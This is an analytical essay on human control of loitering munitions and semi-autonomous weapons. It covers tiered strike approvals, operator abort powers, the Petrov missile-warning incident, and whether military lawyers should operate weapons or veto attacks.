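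A case must go back up the chain of command when it no longer fits the terms of the delegation. The target may be of a type that the subordinate cannot approve, the expected harm may have risen, or nobody may have the facts needed to judge it. A commander's approval can also lapse after it is validly given. In Cherry and Johnson's account, it holds only as long as the attack satisfies the proportionality rule, up to the moment of the strike. Staff must redo their estimates of collateral damage as conditions change. Units also find, track and check planned targets again before they attack, and the results may oblige them to change or cancel the attack.

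US air-defence doctrine has standard orders that let commanders withdraw authority quickly. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. If the commander changes this to "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order, so a single message takes the decision to attack other hostile targets away from every crew. "Cease engagement" stops further firing at a target but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires crews to destroy those missiles if they can. A unit with loitering munitions needs the same distinction, because its weapons may stay in the air for half an hour after launch.

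### Handing a decision to a person or a limit to a machine

When a commander delegates to a duty officer, the officer will still exercise judgment later. If she tells him to keep strikes away from clinics, he will understand that this includes a tent with a red cross on it, even if it went up that morning. But if she enters the clinics' coordinates into a munition, it will avoid only those coordinates. She has made a decision in advance, which the munition applies to whatever it finds, so strictly speaking she has not delegated anything to it.

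The legal scholar Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, examined this difference by treating the soldier as an autonomous weapon too. Even with training, a commander can't predict everything a soldier will do, but the law permits soldiers to fight because they serve under responsible command. Their leaders train them, correct them and build a unit culture that values restraint as well as aggression.

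Field commanders have no similar influence over a weapon's software. They must take its ability to comply with the law "on faith", much as they would with a replacement straight from initial training, though even that soldier starts to absorb the unit's habits on the first day. Corn concludes that the decisive steps to ensure that truly autonomous weapons comply must be taken during development and procurement. For a semi-autonomous munition, the problem is limited to the tasks the software performs, such as following the marked truck through traffic. But commanders can rely on the limits they set only to the extent that testing has shown the munition can keep to them.

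Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), most of them at Australian universities, see more of a resemblance between people and machines. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they propose replacing "control" with "command" as the standard. They start from mission command, a philosophy that NATO and many Western armies have adopted, in which leaders state their purpose and limits and let subordinates choose the method. Under their proposal, the subordinate could be a machine. They argue that close control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to cut.

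Their main example is a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, so it carries on. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%. Its message to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose of saving the soldier's life while staying hidden.

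A human driver would probably have done the same, and the result is sensible for an ambulance, but it would be a bad precedent for a weapon. The commander could still have rejected the detour and turned the vehicle round, but rejecting a strike afterwards would not undo it. The vehicle also had more freedom to act once it lost contact, whereas Miller would allow a weapon to carry on only if its commander had decided beforehand that unsupervised use was lawful. The proposal would also let a machine divide its mission and pass parts of it to other machines. For weapons, that would put several steps of delegation between the commander's decision and the attack.

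*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had brought its title phrase into the debate three years earlier, with a more cautious mechanism. It borrows from medicine the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would likewise sign an advance control directive before a weapon operates beyond the reach of human intervention. To prepare, the commander would work through simulated scenarios with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators, slowing down those that unfold too fast for people to follow and speeding up those in which almost nothing happens for days.

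The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may perform, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and cover safety procedures, how to recover damaged equipment, and the records needed for later review. The commander who signs it would need to know the weapon intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand the key decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility.

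Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, despite some successes, such as with dementia patients. They fail because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways their directives don't cover. War is at least as unpredictable, but Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to the functions people can plan for, which a doctor cannot do with an illness. The analogy is also weak because patients sign for what will happen to their own bodies, while a commander signs mostly for risks to other people, including civilians who have no say in the directive. That is a reason to make a military directive narrower than a medical one.

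### Three levels of approval in one unit

A hypothetical brigade has several crews armed with loitering munitions. Each crew has a leader, usually a sergeant, and an operator who marks the target. The brigade commander divides authority to approve attacks as follows.

| Level | Who approves | Type of target | Expected civilian harm | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crew leader | Tanks, guns and rocket launchers of military design | None | 15 minutes |
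| 2 | Duty officer | Civilian-type vehicles in military use | Damage to property only | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Brigade commander | Buildings and people on foot | Any injury or death | 5 minutes |

If the type of target and the expected harm call for different levels of approval, the higher level decides. Approvals at the higher levels expire sooner because more depends on where civilians are, which can change. Neither the crew leader nor the brigade commander may approve excessive harm. Only division headquarters may approve a target within 300 metres of a hospital.

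The first target is a self-propelled gun firing from a field two kilometres from the nearest house. An analyst confirms what it is, and the crew leader sees nobody near it. She approves the attack at 14:00, the operator marks the gun, and the munition hits it at 14:06. The duty officer learns of the attack from the crew's report, which the brigade commander reads that evening with the day's others, looking for crews who misjudge their level or approve too readily.

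The second target is a rocket launcher on an empty road. The crew leader approves the attack at 14:30. At 14:36, with the munition close to the target, the launcher turns into a village and stops beside a house where a family is sitting in the yard. The launcher is still a lawful military target, and the approval has nine minutes left. But the crew leader now expects an attack to injure civilians, which makes this a level 3 case. Her approval was valid only while she expected no civilian harm, so it ends immediately. The operator keeps the munition circling while the crew leader calls the duty officer. He cannot approve the attack either, so he passes the decision to the brigade commander.

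The munition has ten minutes of battery left. The brigade commander asks what the launcher could hit before dark and learns that her troops will not cross the bridge until midnight. A surveillance drone can follow the launcher in the meantime. She refuses the attack, orders the crew to try again when the launcher is back on the open road, and has the operator ditch the munition in a field. She loses a munition and possibly the target. A crew leader who knew nothing about the crossing would have had no good way to judge whether to accept that loss.

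If the launcher had instead raised its tubes towards the crew's own unit, the crew leader could have acted in self-defence without waiting for brigade. The military advantage would also have been greater, because destroying the launcher might have saved soldiers' lives within the next minute. She would still have had to decide whether the expected harm to the family was excessive.

A failed radio link at 14:36 would have been more dangerous. Under the 2012 wording of the Pentagon's directive, which Miller quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may engage only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. That would not have protected the family, because the operator had already selected the launcher and the rule does not cover changes in a target's surroundings. The brigade commander has to cover that case with a cut-off instruction, such as an order that any munition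 that loses contact before its final dive must fly to an empty field.

### The distant commander and the old approval

The second target also shows a weakness in the case for the commander. When greater expected harm requires approval from a higher level, the most delicate decisions can go to the person with the oldest information. Here, the decision moved from people who were watching the yard to a commander who could see it only if the video reached her headquarters. She had the authority and would have to answer for the decision, but she depended on others for information and had only minutes to decide.

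Asking the senior commander for approval may still be worthwhile, because she knows what the target is worth and what else could be done about it. The crew should give her their information and treat her approval as permission to attack under the conditions they described. Cherry and Johnson place the duty of constant care on the commander throughout the mission, but say other members of the command can also fulfil it. If she approves an attack on the parked launcher because the family has gone indoors at the far end of the house, and the children then come back out, the crew must break off without asking her again.

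Advance approval can fail more completely when a weapon searches for targets itself. A commander might order a duty officer to "attack any rocket launcher in the eastern sector this week." The order is broad, but the officer would still consider each launcher as it appeared. If the same order is programmed into the weapon, the commander has formally decided on every attack without knowing where or when one will happen or who will be nearby, and nobody considers the individual launchers.

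Deveraux's framework could allow something close to this. He wants US policy to accept that a trained and certified staff has exercised appropriate human judgment once it has properly planned a lawful attack. He draws on Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who would require only that the weapon's use be part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Work's wording does not limit how old that decision may be or how large an area it may cover. Staff using Deveraux's checklist would set limits on both, but he leaves the size of those limits mostly to the mission's planners.

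The history Work recounts is a reason to be stricter. The US Air Force and Army once developed a small munition that could search an area for vehicles and attack them without further human input. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions.

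Narrow limits are the most direct remedy. An approval for one launcher on one stretch of road is easy to check against the facts, and if the launcher leaves the road, the approval ends. But the unit will lose some targets that a broader approval would have covered.

Expiry times help when information is likely to go out of date, but they are not enough on their own. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can travel 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes that the crew leader's approval lasts, and in the example it reached the village in six minutes. An approval therefore needs a geographic limit as well as an expiry time, and both should depend on how fast the target and any civilians can move.

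A duty to refer back deals with changes that nobody wrote into the limits. It requires a working link and a person with time to answer. If forty munitions each produce one question an hour, a commander who handles all of them has 90 seconds for each and no time for anything else. She will soon be approving whatever the crews recommend. She can avoid this by giving crew leaders authority to settle the simple cases, so that only the difficult ones reach her. Jamming is harder to overcome. If a munition must stop when it loses its link, the enemy can defeat it by cutting that link, so armies will be tempted to relax the rule. They may be able to do so lawfully in an empty desert, but if a commander is to decide on strikes over a village, the army has to accept losing a strike when the link is cut.

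All three safeguards also need someone to notice when a limit no longer fits the facts. The brigade commander had to consider the family in the yard only after the crew saw them and recognised that the decision was no longer theirs.

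## The case for the trained operator

The operator is usually the first person who can see that circumstances have changed since a strike was approved, and may be the only one who still has time to stop it. Suppose a loitering munition starts its dive 600 metres from a truck and flies at 40 metres a second, so it will arrive in 15 seconds. If a child on a bicycle comes round the corner halfway through, the operator has seven or eight seconds left. That is enough time to press an abort control, but not to describe the scene to a duty officer, wait for his decision and carry it out.

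The operator also knows how the weapon behaves. Suppose the software's tracking marker sometimes jumps from one truck to another when two pass under a bridge together. An operator who has flown the munition for months will widen the camera's view before the bridge and check that the marker comes out on the right truck. A commander who glances at the same video will see a marker on a truck and have no reason to suspect it is the wrong one.

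This advantage doesn't extend to the wider operation, so the case for the operator is strongest for decisions that don't depend on it.

### Guiding, observing and terminating

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises a 2025 series in the journal *International Law Studies* whose three parts cover software designers, commanders and operators. It gives operators three functions: guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating its attacks. The series is about autonomous weapons, but these functions also fit a munition whose operator marks the target.

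*Guiding* means authorising updates or adjustments that keep the weapon within the commander's intent and the law. While the munition circles, the analyst might report that medics have put up a tent north of the road. The operator would then move the circle south and mark the tent as a place to avoid. This changes how the attack unfolds but not its target. If she moved the marker to a second truck, she would be choosing a new target and would need engagement authority.

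*Observing* means watching the weapon and its surroundings in real time. The operator has to monitor the battery, the radio link and the tracking marker as well as the road. She needs to notice if the picture freezes for three seconds, because a street that looks empty on her screen may no longer be.

*Terminating* means ending an attack that risks breaking the law or exceeding the mission's limits. If the truck pulls into a petrol station where families are queuing, the operator has a legal reason to break off. If it leaves the area where the unit may attack, she must break off even if nobody is near it. The munition still carries explosives and has to come down, so she should have picked a safe place for it to land before the dive began.

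The operator has to divide their attention among the functions. An operator who guides four munitions at once can watch each for at most a quarter of the time.

### Three powers an operator can hold

Armed forces can let an operator fire on her own judgement, carry out attacks that someone else has approved, or abort without asking permission. These powers require different knowledge, and an operator can hold one without the others.

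An operator who is allowed to fire on her own judgement has engagement authority. She has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, so she needs to know much of what the commander knows about the operation. She can manage with less if her brigade limits her authority to cases where she expects no civilian harm, as the brigade in the earlier example did for its crew leaders.

Carrying out an approved attack still takes judgement. If the duty officer approves an attack on a white truck at a farm gate, the operator must find the truck, make sure it is the right one, and choose when and from what direction the weapon dives. If she finds two white trucks there, she may not guess which one the officer meant.

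The power to abort requires the least knowledge of the wider operation. If the operator sees a family in the yard and knows that the duty officer approved an attack on an empty one, she can break off and report without deciding whether harm to the family would be excessive. Someone who knows more about the operation can then decide whether to approve a new attack.

A mistaken abort in a strike like this usually means losing a munition or a target, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken strike, which is a good reason to let the operator abort without permission. With the ship's gun, however, a mistaken cease-fire could lead to the loss of the ship, so the captain should decide beforehand what the sailor must see before stopping it. An operator also shouldn't abort because she thinks a launcher isn't worth a munition, but she can raise that concern before the dive.

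### An operator who can only abort

Suppose a corporal can abort attacks but can't start them. Whether this satisfies a demand for human control depends mostly on who chose the target.

If the duty officer chose the truck, a person has decided to attack it, and the corporal can respond to late changes. Together they can meet the demand if the corporal has a clear picture, enough time and no reason to fear punishment for an honest mistake. Her low rank is not a legal obstacle, but she must be willing to stop an attack that a major has approved.

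If software chose the truck, the only human contribution to the choice is that the corporal did not object. The attack goes ahead whether she agrees with it, is unsure, or is looking at another screen.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that a human should choose the target by default, with or without suggestions from software. Their paper, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, distinguishes five levels of control, from a human who selects and attacks targets to a program that does both alone. They would allow less human control than the default only as an exception. A human who merely approves the program's choice may be enough when planners have already settled on the target. A supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, that defends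 a site or vehicle with people in it. States would have to agree on these exceptions internationally.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful attacks, make someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives and property. The corporal can help prevent unlawful attacks. It is harder to hold her accountable for an attack she didn't start, and if she does nothing, she may not have made any decision about it.

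One reply is that the commander made the decision when she planned the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini associate this "wider loop" view with the Netherlands and object that it doesn't work for targets that turn up later, especially among civilians. They also say a weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm is a compelling reason for more human control. On their approach, a loitering munition that hunts for its own targets over a town is very poorly suited to a supervisor who can only abort.

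An operator may need more than the power to approve every attack. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, distinguishes human control, which includes timely intervention, from human judgement, which means analysing the circumstances to determine whether the target is lawful. An operator who can accept or reject an object the sensors have found has control in this sense, but to exercise judgement she must also be able to find out what the object is and who is near it.

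The US targeting doctrine reported by NDTV warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also foresees a shift towards humans monitoring AI, which could leave operators with only the power to abort. That power is worth having in almost any attack, but outside narrow defensive uses it is a poor substitute for having a human choose the target.

### Petrov and the missile warning

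Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, was responsible for registering launches and reporting them to the military and political leadership. He had no authority to fire anything. Thirty years later, in the BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that the protocol left the decision about the warning to him but required him to base it on the computer readouts.

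Petrov said in the interview that he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction, though in many retellings he stays silent. He was never sure it was a malfunction, and later put the odds at 50–50. Twenty-three minutes after the call, nothing had happened. His superiors reprimanded him a few days later for mistakes in the logbook.

He had reasons to doubt the warning. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, although the protocol treated the operators as a support service. The warning also seemed too clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning its algorithms and also worked regular 12-hour shifts. The system had entered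 service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

Petrov was an unusual operator. He was a lieutenant colonel, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes him as the commander of the bunker. He believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

The good outcome proves little by itself. If the missiles had been real, the same telephone call would have given the Soviet leadership minutes less warning, and nobody would cite it as an argument for discretion. Specialists also disagree about how much depended on the call. Some point out that several layers of assessment stood above Petrov's centre and that Soviet forces planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating. Others think frightened leaders with only minutes to decide might have launched.

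Petrov's reasons support operator discretion because they were good before anyone knew the outcome. They justify letting a knowledgeable operator refuse to treat a machine's output as fact, but not letting operators fire on their own judgement, a power Petrov never had.

His report is harder to defend. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, though he thought there was an even chance that it hadn't. Had he reported the warning, the radar evidence and his doubts, his superiors could have weighed them, although the protocol may have left little room for such a report. An operator who aborts a strike should likewise report what she saw and how sure she was, because someone else may have to decide whether to try again.

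### Rules for stepping back in

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp cite the 1983 incident, without naming Petrov, to show why humans should be able to reenter a decision left to a machine. They assume that states will eventually use fully autonomous weapons, after confirming that the weapons can comply with the law. They want such weapons to have "reentry" command pathways, and a structure of authority and accountability for the people who use them.

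The structure has to deal with three problems. First, people hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, so states must actively encourage them to intervene when circumstances call for it. Second, commanders must be able to control the weapon, or at least turn it off, if they are to fairly be held responsible for it. Third, the person who intervenes may be wrong. Jensen and Sharp would excuse an intervention that was justified in the circumstances, whatever its result, but hold people responsible if they wrongly stop a weapon from working properly or cause it to act unlawfully.

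Judging people by what they knew is fair, and Petrov's doubts would probably meet that standard. But if an operator can be punished for a bad intervention and not for doing nothing, she will tend to do nothing. To counter this, a unit would need to treat an unreasonable failure to abort at least as seriously as an unreasonable abort.

Jensen and Sharp refer to "a commander or military member" stepping in, which leaves the choice of person open. For the brigade's munitions, the operator could be allowed to abort an attack at once and send the munition back to circling, but only the person who approved the attack, or someone more senior, could order it to resume. The operator could then stop an attack quickly without taking over the decision to attack.

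### Training and certification

Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, the armed services must certify that operators have been trained and periodically review that training, so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions, including possible enemy interference. The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator.

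Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, officials must verify that the training and controls have been shown to let people exercise appropriate judgement. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive sets no minimum rank, number of hours or pass mark for operators. Two services could therefore certify people on the same munition after very different courses, and neither would have to show that its operators can spot a misplaced tracking marker in five seconds.

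Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a treaty should oblige states to teach users the limits of autonomous targeting. The treaty would also require designs that give operators understandable information about how the machine processes data and why it suggests an action. The design requirement matters because training alone can't help an operator whose screen doesn't show the reason for a mistake.

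Recent US orders on counter-drone weapons emphasise both training and speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 states that delivering a system is not a success unless operators are trained and can use it lawfully and safely. The memorandum also allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, so that operators can use a system while officials finish the longer-term documentation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The interim approvals do not postpone training, but a unit that must use a weapon sooner has less time to practise with it.

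The US Army may eventually have more specialists. Its guidance of 1 October 2026 orders an expansion of career fields in unmanned systems and robotics, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would authorise a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own career fields. Someone who works on these weapons for years can learn their faults better than a soldier who takes one course and then moves to another job.

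### The objection that operators have the least control

The *International Law Studies* series accepts that operators may, in some ways, have less control than anyone else involved with the weapon. Designers choose the data that train the software and decide what appears on the screen. Commanders decide where and when to use the weapon. The operator acts last and may face a machine that acts too fast, a watch that lasts too long or a display that hides uncertainty. Operators can also trust the machine too much, as some Patriot air-defence missile crews did in 2003. If policy still describes the operator as the main safeguard, she may take the blame for a failure that others made likely.

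The series replies that operators remain essential as the final safeguard, but not the only one, and that designers and commanders should use the earlier stages to reduce the limits on what operators can do. Another reply is that designers and commanders influence far more attacks than any operator does, but usually can't see what is happening in a particular one. When the child on the bicycle appears, the operator may be the only person who still has any control over the attack, and only for a few seconds.

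That reply works only if others have given the operator a real chance to intervene. She needs a live picture, a working abort control and few enough munitions to watch. A commander who lets one operator send in four munitions at once has accepted that at any moment nobody may be watching three of them.

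## Whether legal advisers should operate weapons or hold a veto

An operator who sees a child ride into a munition's path can tell without a lawyer that she should break off the attack. Other attacks raise legal questions she may be unable to answer, such as whether a bus that carried soldiers yesterday is still a lawful target, or whether two likely civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying one rocket launcher. Armed forces employ legal advisers to help with such questions, and could also let them operate the weapon or veto attacks.

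A lawyer can take part in an attack in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the lawyer does | If the lawyer objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer as operator | Marks the target, starts the dive and can break it off | No attack, unless someone else takes the controls |
| Required agreement | Reviews the attack and must agree before it starts | No attack |
| Advice on each attack | Gives an opinion to whoever decides | The commander can still attack |
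| Limits set beforehand | Helps write the rules of engagement, reviews the weapon and trains crews | Commanders may change the orders, but nobody asks the lawyer about a particular attack |

Required agreement gives the lawyer a veto, which goes beyond the advice that Article 82 requires.

US forces mostly combine advice with limits set beforehand. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) sums up the relationship between military lawyers (JAGs) and commanders as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". A former chief judge of the top US military appeals court wrote the paper with three retired senior military lawyers. It explains that a commander answers for everything the unit does, whatever the legal advice was.

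In remarks that Hvylya's *The ultimate lawyer is the commander* took from The Economist, a former American commander said that a lawyer reviewing targets describes the consequences of an attack but doesn't forbid it. That is enough for a lawful attack that carries risks, but not for an unlawful one. The Cipher Brief's *A Dangerous Precedent* argues that a command's legal adviser must object to any decision that conflicts with binding law. The commander can still overrule the objection.

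### The argument for giving lawyers control

There seems to be no published defence of putting lawyers at the controls of semi-autonomous weapons or giving them a formal veto over each attack. The *International Law Studies* series that Just Security summarised does not include legal advisers among the people who exercise human control. The argument therefore has to be reconstructed from the reasons that people give for valuing legal advice:

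1. The hardest judgments in an attack are legal ones.
2. Lawyers are trained to make those judgments, and most commanders and operators are not.
3. Lawyers are under less pressure to complete the mission, so they judge more fairly.
4. Lawyers should therefore control the weapon, or at least be able to block its use.

The three premises alone don't justify a veto. If all three are true, commanders have good reason to listen to lawyers, but they can do that without giving up any authority. A veto is justified only if commanders ignore good advice often enough that overruling them would prevent more harm than mistaken vetoes would cause.

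### What commanders ask of their lawyers

The best evidence on how commanders treat legal advice comes from the geographer Craig Jones, who interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and others with targeting experience. His research focused on US and Israeli air operations. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021), he reported that commanders sometimes wanted something close to permission from their lawyers. Lawyers from both countries told him that commanders repeatedly asked, "can we go ahead?" One said his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate. Another felt more like a chaplain, because commanders came to him for moral absolution.

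In a separate article, Jones described lawyers' unease at this power. One called himself "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". Yet lawyers whose advice was unwelcome were often told to "stay in their lane".

The closest thing to required agreement in Jones's account comes from a US special operations task force in Baghdad during the war against Islamic State. Certain strikes needed approval from lawyers, other staff and the controllers who direct aircraft onto targets. Each had a table tennis paddle that was green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle was green, so a lawyer could hold up an attack but could not order one. Getting every approval sometimes took seconds, and the commander cleared thousands of strikes this way.

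Jones also found commanders who disregarded their lawyers. One legal adviser in Afghanistan said he had made it "crystal clear" that a strike on a convoy should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded him, and the vehicles were carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting.

These interviews show that lawyers are sometimes deferred to and sometimes disregarded, but not how often. Lawyers may also overstate their own influence. Even so, the convoy case strongly supports a veto, because a lawyer with one could have stopped the attack based on facts he already had.

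Some commanders have asked lawyers for permission to attack, which is a reason for caution about giving lawyers a veto. A lawyer who answers "yes" to "can we go ahead?" may mean only that the attack would be lawful, while the commander takes the answer to mean that attacking is the right thing to do. Requiring the lawyer's signature would make that confusion more likely, since the commander could point to it as proof that somebody had approved the strike.

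Mandatory review can also bring lawyers in too late. The Air Force JAG Corps' *The JAG in the Arena* quotes Judge James Baker, who observes that most legal advice in national security comes from custom and personal contact, not from rules that require it. He says lawyers without presence and persuasion will contribute only where review is mandatory, "as a last stop on the bus route". A brigade lawyer who sees a strike plan only when it needs her signature has missed the chance to suggest a smaller warhead or a better time.

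### Whether the hardest judgments are legal

Proportionality is a legal rule, but applying it requires a military judgment. In 2000 a committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal examined NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and considered how to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh the two the same way. It also expected commanders with different doctrine, combat experience and national histories to disagree in close cases. It suggested using the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

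The passage is advice to a prosecutor and doesn't bind any court or army. It also leaves lawyers free to assess proportionality, as prosecutors and judges must do after an attack. But a lawyer must judge the target's military value as a reasonable commander would, which requires knowing about the operation. If the target is a bridge, for example, a lawyer beside the brigade commander can learn that a battalion will cross it at midnight, while a lawyer at a munition's controls may know no more about the crossing than any other operator.

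The committee added that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that the civilian harm was clearly disproportionate. A lawyer can recognise such a case without knowing the target's precise value. If a launcher has fired its last rocket and broken down beside a crowded clinic, almost no plausible estimate of its military value would justify the attack. The reasonable commander standard is therefore compatible with a narrow veto over clearly unlawful attacks. If the veto also covered close cases, the lawyer's judgement of a target's value would replace the commander's.

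Many hard judgments are about facts rather than law. The lawyer in the convoy case objected because nobody had established who was in the vehicles, and an analyst could have given the same warning. If a commander must choose between two blurred images of a truck, someone who can interpret the images is more useful than someone who knows Article 57.

Lawyers also give advice that goes beyond the law. Baker and colleagues distinguish advice about what the law requires from prudential advice about lawful options, including how a decision would look in the *Washington Post*. Commanders benefit from both kinds, but a lawyer with a veto would have to keep them strictly apart. Otherwise, she could block a lawful attack because it would look bad.

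### Legal training and weapon skill

US military lawyers receive extensive training in operational law, which covers the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement. They also write wills, settle claims, prosecute and defend soldiers, and advise on contracts. The armed services have about 5,000 lawyers on active duty, roughly 0.4% of the force, and at any given time many are doing work unrelated to targeting. Legal expertise doesn't equip anyone to fly a munition, but experiments have tested how far it improves judgments about attacks.

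A lawyer who operated weapons would need the same certification and months of practice as any other operator. If she spends most of the week in court, her skills will fade. A brigade that keeps ten crews working round the clock in three shifts would also need 30 lawyers to operate its munitions, far more than it normally has.

An army could train some lawyers to this standard. Their practice with the weapon would then make them good operators, and their legal knowledge would be an extra. But it may be cheaper to teach operators the small part of the law they need most often: what makes a target lawful, what cancels an approval and when to refer a case upwards.

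### Independence and reviewing one's own attack

Lawyers have legal protections that operators lack. US law bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the military services' top lawyers, and similarly protects judge advocates who advise commanders in the field.

In practice, working in a headquarters limits a lawyer's independence. She eats with the staff, shares their danger and wants them to win. Many of the lawyers Jones interviewed stressed the importance of "fitting-in" with commanders. In the 1991 Gulf War, an air force planner had a legal adviser removed from the targeting cell over a clash of personalities. Cohen (2025), an Army captain, writes in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that judge advocates face moral and ethical conflicts daily, most often in national security law. He wants the Army to do more to remove them from such conflicts.

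Kramer and Schmitt, in *Lawyers on Horseback?*, reject the complaint that lawyers obstruct operations. But they also consider lawyers uniquely well placed to make sure that forces on the battlefield follow civilian leaders' preferences. To that extent, a lawyer represents the government's policy as well as the law, and could use a veto to enforce either.

A lawyer who fires the weapon loses much of the independence she was chosen for. Suppose she marks a truck as a target, the munition hits it, and the brigade learns that the truck was carrying a family. The commander needs advice on whether to open an investigation, what to preserve as evidence and whether to stop using the munition. The lawyer is now a witness, and possibly a suspect, so she can't give that advice impartially.

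A legal adviser who fires the weapon has a much stronger conflict of interest than one who only recommended the attack. Both have a reputation to protect, so a different lawyer should handle a serious investigation in either case. Having the adviser fire also removes the check before the strike, because the same person would propose the dive and review it. The brigade would then need a second lawyer to advise on the first one's attacks. It could get the same protection by leaving the controls with a trained operator and having the first lawyer advise.

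### Lawyers' authority in four forces

Armed forces differ in how they separate lawyers from commanders.

| Force | The lawyer's position | Who directs the legal opinion | Authority over an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army | Officer in a specialist legal corps | Statute protects independent advice | Advises |
| US Marine Corps | Line officer designated as a judge advocate | Statute protects independent advice | Advises, unless serving in a command post |
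| Germany | Normally a civil servant | A supervising legal adviser | Advises |
| Israel | Officer in a separate legal chain | The Military Advocate General's corps | Advises; officials describe its legal opinions as binding |

The US Code, as reproduced by Baker and colleagues, defines an Army judge advocate as an officer of the Judge Advocate General's Corps, but a Marine one as an officer of the Marine Corps "designated" a judge advocate. Marine lawyers attend the same basic officer course as future infantry officers and can hold commands outside legal work. A Marine lawyer who commanded a unit could therefore approve a strike, but her authority would come from the command, and she would need another lawyer's advice.

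Germany's 1992 military manual gives a legal adviser direct access to the commander. The commander can direct the adviser only on general aspects of duty, while a supervising legal adviser gives instructions on legal matters. This protects German advisers well from a commander who wants a different answer, but the manual doesn't require their consent to an attack. The advisers are normally civilians, though they usually wear uniform on operations abroad. Having civilians operate weapons would raise separate legal problems.

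Israel gives its military lawyers more power. Under a standing order of its high command, the Military Advocate General is subject only to the law in carrying out his duties. Lawyers in the field take professional direction from his corps, not from the commanders they advise. If the corps's opinions bind commanders, as Israeli officials have said, a lawyer who finds a planned attack unlawful has something close to a veto. The commander still decides whether to carry out an attack that the lawyer considers lawful.

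A veto works only when somebody consults the lawyer. Jones found that lawyers have a smaller and less regular role in urgent attacks than in planned ones, and are sometimes left out entirely. A veto therefore gives less protection than it seems to if operations room staff can treat a strike as too urgent for legal review.

### Changes in the United States since 2025

Events in the United States have tested how well legal protections preserve military lawyers' independence. In February 2025, Secretary Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) counts only the Army and Air Force dismissals. Hegseth claimed the lawyers were "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to Defense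 One (2026). In March 2025, he commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps.

Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) describes Congress's response, a clause in the compromise version of the 2026 defence bill that would require the defence secretary to notify lawmakers and give a reason soon after dismissing a top military lawyer. The clause would make dismissals more visible but wouldn't prevent them.

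On 11 March 2026, Hegseth ordered the services to review how they divide legal work between judge advocates and the mostly civilian offices of their general counsels. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), recommends that judge advocates keep military justice, operational law and the law of armed conflict. Contracts, property and most other civilian matters would go to the general counsels. Any recommendation must preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make changes.

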